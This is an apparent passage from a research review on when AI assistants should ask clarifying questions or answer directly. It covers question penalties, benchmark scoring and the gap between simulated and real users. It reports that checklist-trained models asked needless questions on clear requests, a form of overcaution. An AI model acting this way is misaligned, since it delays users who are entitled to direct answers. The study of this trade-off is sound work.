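A model with 7 billion parameters got slightly more right than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but better questions may not explain all of the gain, because training also raised the small model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions, with nothing missing, from 65% to 94%. Gemini got more than half the answers right while seldom collecting all the missing details, which suggests that many of them weren't essential.

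The last column counts only questions asked after the model has everything it needs. It omits pointless questions asked earlier, so the low figures don't show that the model rarely wastes the user's time.

Checklist training also made the model ask when it didn't need to. Every training request had something missing or false, so the model never practised answering a clear one. On IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks, the original model answered every clear task directly, while the trained model did so only 62.5% of the time. All the published rates for clear tasks are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that there were only eight such tasks and that the drop came from three of them. Even so, a drop is what one would expect from training without clear requests.

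### Giving the model a price for each question

Models trained with CIGAsk or AskBench have a fixed willingness to ask. With the method from Berant and colleagues, a developer can instead adjust it without retraining the model, by changing the prompt's penalties for asking questions and for longer answers. They measured accuracy on a 100-point scale and, in training, subtracted 0, 2 or 20 points for each question and 0.1, 0.7 or 5 points for each word of the final answer.

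For each request, the program ran many conversations with different interpretations of the request and different penalties. It then found which course of action, such as asking before answering, scored best on average across the interpretations, and trained the model on good conversations that followed it. Averaging matters because a guess sometimes scores very well by luck, and a model trained on those cases would learn to guess.

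The table shows how often models asked on AmbigQA at each penalty.

| Model | No penalty | 2 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt only | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt only | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as questions became more expensive. Gemini 3 Flash moved in the right direction, but less than the trained model.

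On the PACIFIC questions, the trained model also outscored the original model, whether the original always asked or always answered. After penalties, the trained model averaged 54.3 points on ambiguous requests and 65.7 on clear ones. The original got 45.5 and 46.9 when it always asked, and 42.4 and 56.9 when it always answered. Li, Wu and Meng report higher accuracy for CIGAsk than for the trained model, but the figures are not directly comparable because half of the requests in Berant and colleagues' test were ambiguous.

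The penalty has more control over how often the model asks than over which requests it asks about. When the penalty on AmbigQA rose from 0 to 20 points, some requests were no longer worth asking about. The trained model made only 45% of the changes it should have made, and only about half of the changes it did make were right.

Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, use a penalty that grows with each question. Their assistant corrects health misinformation, and may first ask what the user believes and why. After *n* questions, the reward favours another one only if

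expected quality after asking − quality of answering now > c × n

where *c* is a fixed cost. With Llama-3.1-8B, the trained assistant's corrections scored 0.72 for quality in 3.6 turns on average, while a fixed set of questions scored 0.71 in 5 turns. A simple rule based on the model's confidence scored 0.69 in only 1.3 turns, so most of the benefit was available without this training.

A model can also weigh the drawbacks of each option without being trained to do so. REVOIR, for example, takes this approach, but it has to repeat the calculation for every request.

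### How to test the choice

A fair test must include both clear and unclear requests, because an assistant could do well on unclear requests alone by always asking, or on clear ones alone by never asking. The test must also count missed questions and needless questions separately.

Suppose a test has 100 requests, 60 clear and 40 unclear. Each unclear request has two equally likely readings. Every assistant answers the clear requests correctly, and gets half of the unclear ones right if it guesses and all of them right if it asks. A right answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and each clarifying question subtracts 0.4.

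| Assistant | Missed questions (of 40) | Needless questions (of 60) | Right answers | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 40 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| Always asks | 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Asks about a random half | 20 | 30 | 90 | 50 | 60 |
| Chooses fairly well | 8 | 6 | 96 | 38 | 76.8 |
| Chooses perfectly | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 84 |

The first three assistants ignore the request, and all score 60. The assistant that always asks would tie for first place if assistants were ranked only by right answers, and the one that never asks would win if they were ranked only by how few questions they asked.

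The ranking depends on the penalty for asking a question. The assistant that chooses fairly well beats the first three if that penalty is between about 0.13 and 0.84 points. Always asking scores higher if the penalty is smaller, and never asking scores higher if it is larger. Since nobody knows the right penalty for every user, a report should give the separate counts and show the score at several penalties.

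The results also depend on the share of requests that are unclear. If only 10 requests in 100 were unclear and the error rates stayed the same, the assistant that chooses fairly well would ask 8 useful questions and 9 needless ones. Developers should therefore estimate what share of their own users' requests are unclear before they apply results from a test in which half are.

A request labeled "ambiguous" may not need a question from every model, so the label doesn't reliably show which questions are needless. A more direct method is to compare the assistant's results on each request when it can ask a question and when it must answer immediately. If asking doesn't improve the results, the question was needless for that assistant. Each version needs several runs because results vary by chance.

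A scoring rule can also penalize good behaviour. In a stricter version of AskBench, the model's first message had to be a question, and any answer in it counted as a failure. On requests with false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in its first message in 387 of 400 cases and scored 1%. It got 84% right under the ordinary rules. A user who thinks metformin, a diabetes drug, works by stimulating insulin needs a correction and gains little from being asked first whether they meant metformin.

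The graders also need checking. On 50 AskBench conversations, three judge models agreed at least 96% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but only 60–80% of the time on how to score the questions the assistant asked along the way. Accuracy figures from such a test are therefore more reliable than its figures for question quality.

None of the training methods described here gave the model a search tool, so it learned only to choose between asking and answering. A model that learned to ask for every missing detail could easily ask for something already in the user's files. A complete test would include requests that need a search, as DiscoBench does, along with clear requests that need neither a search nor a question.

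### How cooperative simulated users are

Most of these results depend on a language model that plays the user. CIGAsk's simulated user has a precise goal, replies in under 20 words, and asks the assistant to be more specific if a question is vague. AskBench's simulated user gives only the details the assistant asks for. Neither loses interest, leaves the conversation or deliberately gives the wrong year.

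A simulated user can still give wrong answers by accident. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, CIGAsk's accuracy hardly changed, at 0.783. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 0.677, and the share of ambiguous requests that CIGAsk asked about fell from 87% to 46%. In eight conversations that were checked, the smaller model's reply matched its intended meaning only once. For example, it might reply "research and development" when it was supposed to mean administrative expenses. The assistant had learned, correctly for that user, that asking seldom helped. STaR-GATE's advantage also shrank when the simulated user changed, from 72% to 65% with one replacement and 62% with another.

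*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), the largest comparison of simulated users with people, tested the same agent with 31 simulated users and 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds.

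Volunteered details can greatly change the results of a test of asking. Suppose the users in the 100-request example mention the missing detail without being asked in half of the unclear cases. The assistant that never asks now gets 90 right and scores 80 instead of 60. The one that chooses fairly well scores 86.4, so its lead shrinks from 16.8 points to 6.4. A test therefore understates the harm of not asking if its simulated users volunteer details too readily, and overstates it if they reveal nothing unless asked. The review of questions in *Ask Less, Ask Better* likewise helped GPT-6 Astra only when simulated users held back details.

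Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks. Tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Switching the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points, more than many of the differences between training methods. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English, so a test could miss problems that mainly affect those users.

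One remedy is to train the simulated user on real conversations instead of telling an assistant model to act like a person. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), reports that when researchers did this, assistants' measured performance fell substantially. However, checks on simulated users can miss flaws. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test of three sets of such checks, using a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others. The biased feedback changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the three sets of checks detected it.

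CollabLLM's study suggests that training with an imperfect simulated user can still help real people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also reports that strategies learned with simulated users carried over to people. People answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, an effect the simulation's simple model of impatience was not designed to capture. The paper suggests that people may stop answering once they feel they have said enough, and keep answering while something important is still missing. A simulated user that loses patience after a set number of questions would behave differently, and an assistant trained with it could learn to stop asking too soon.
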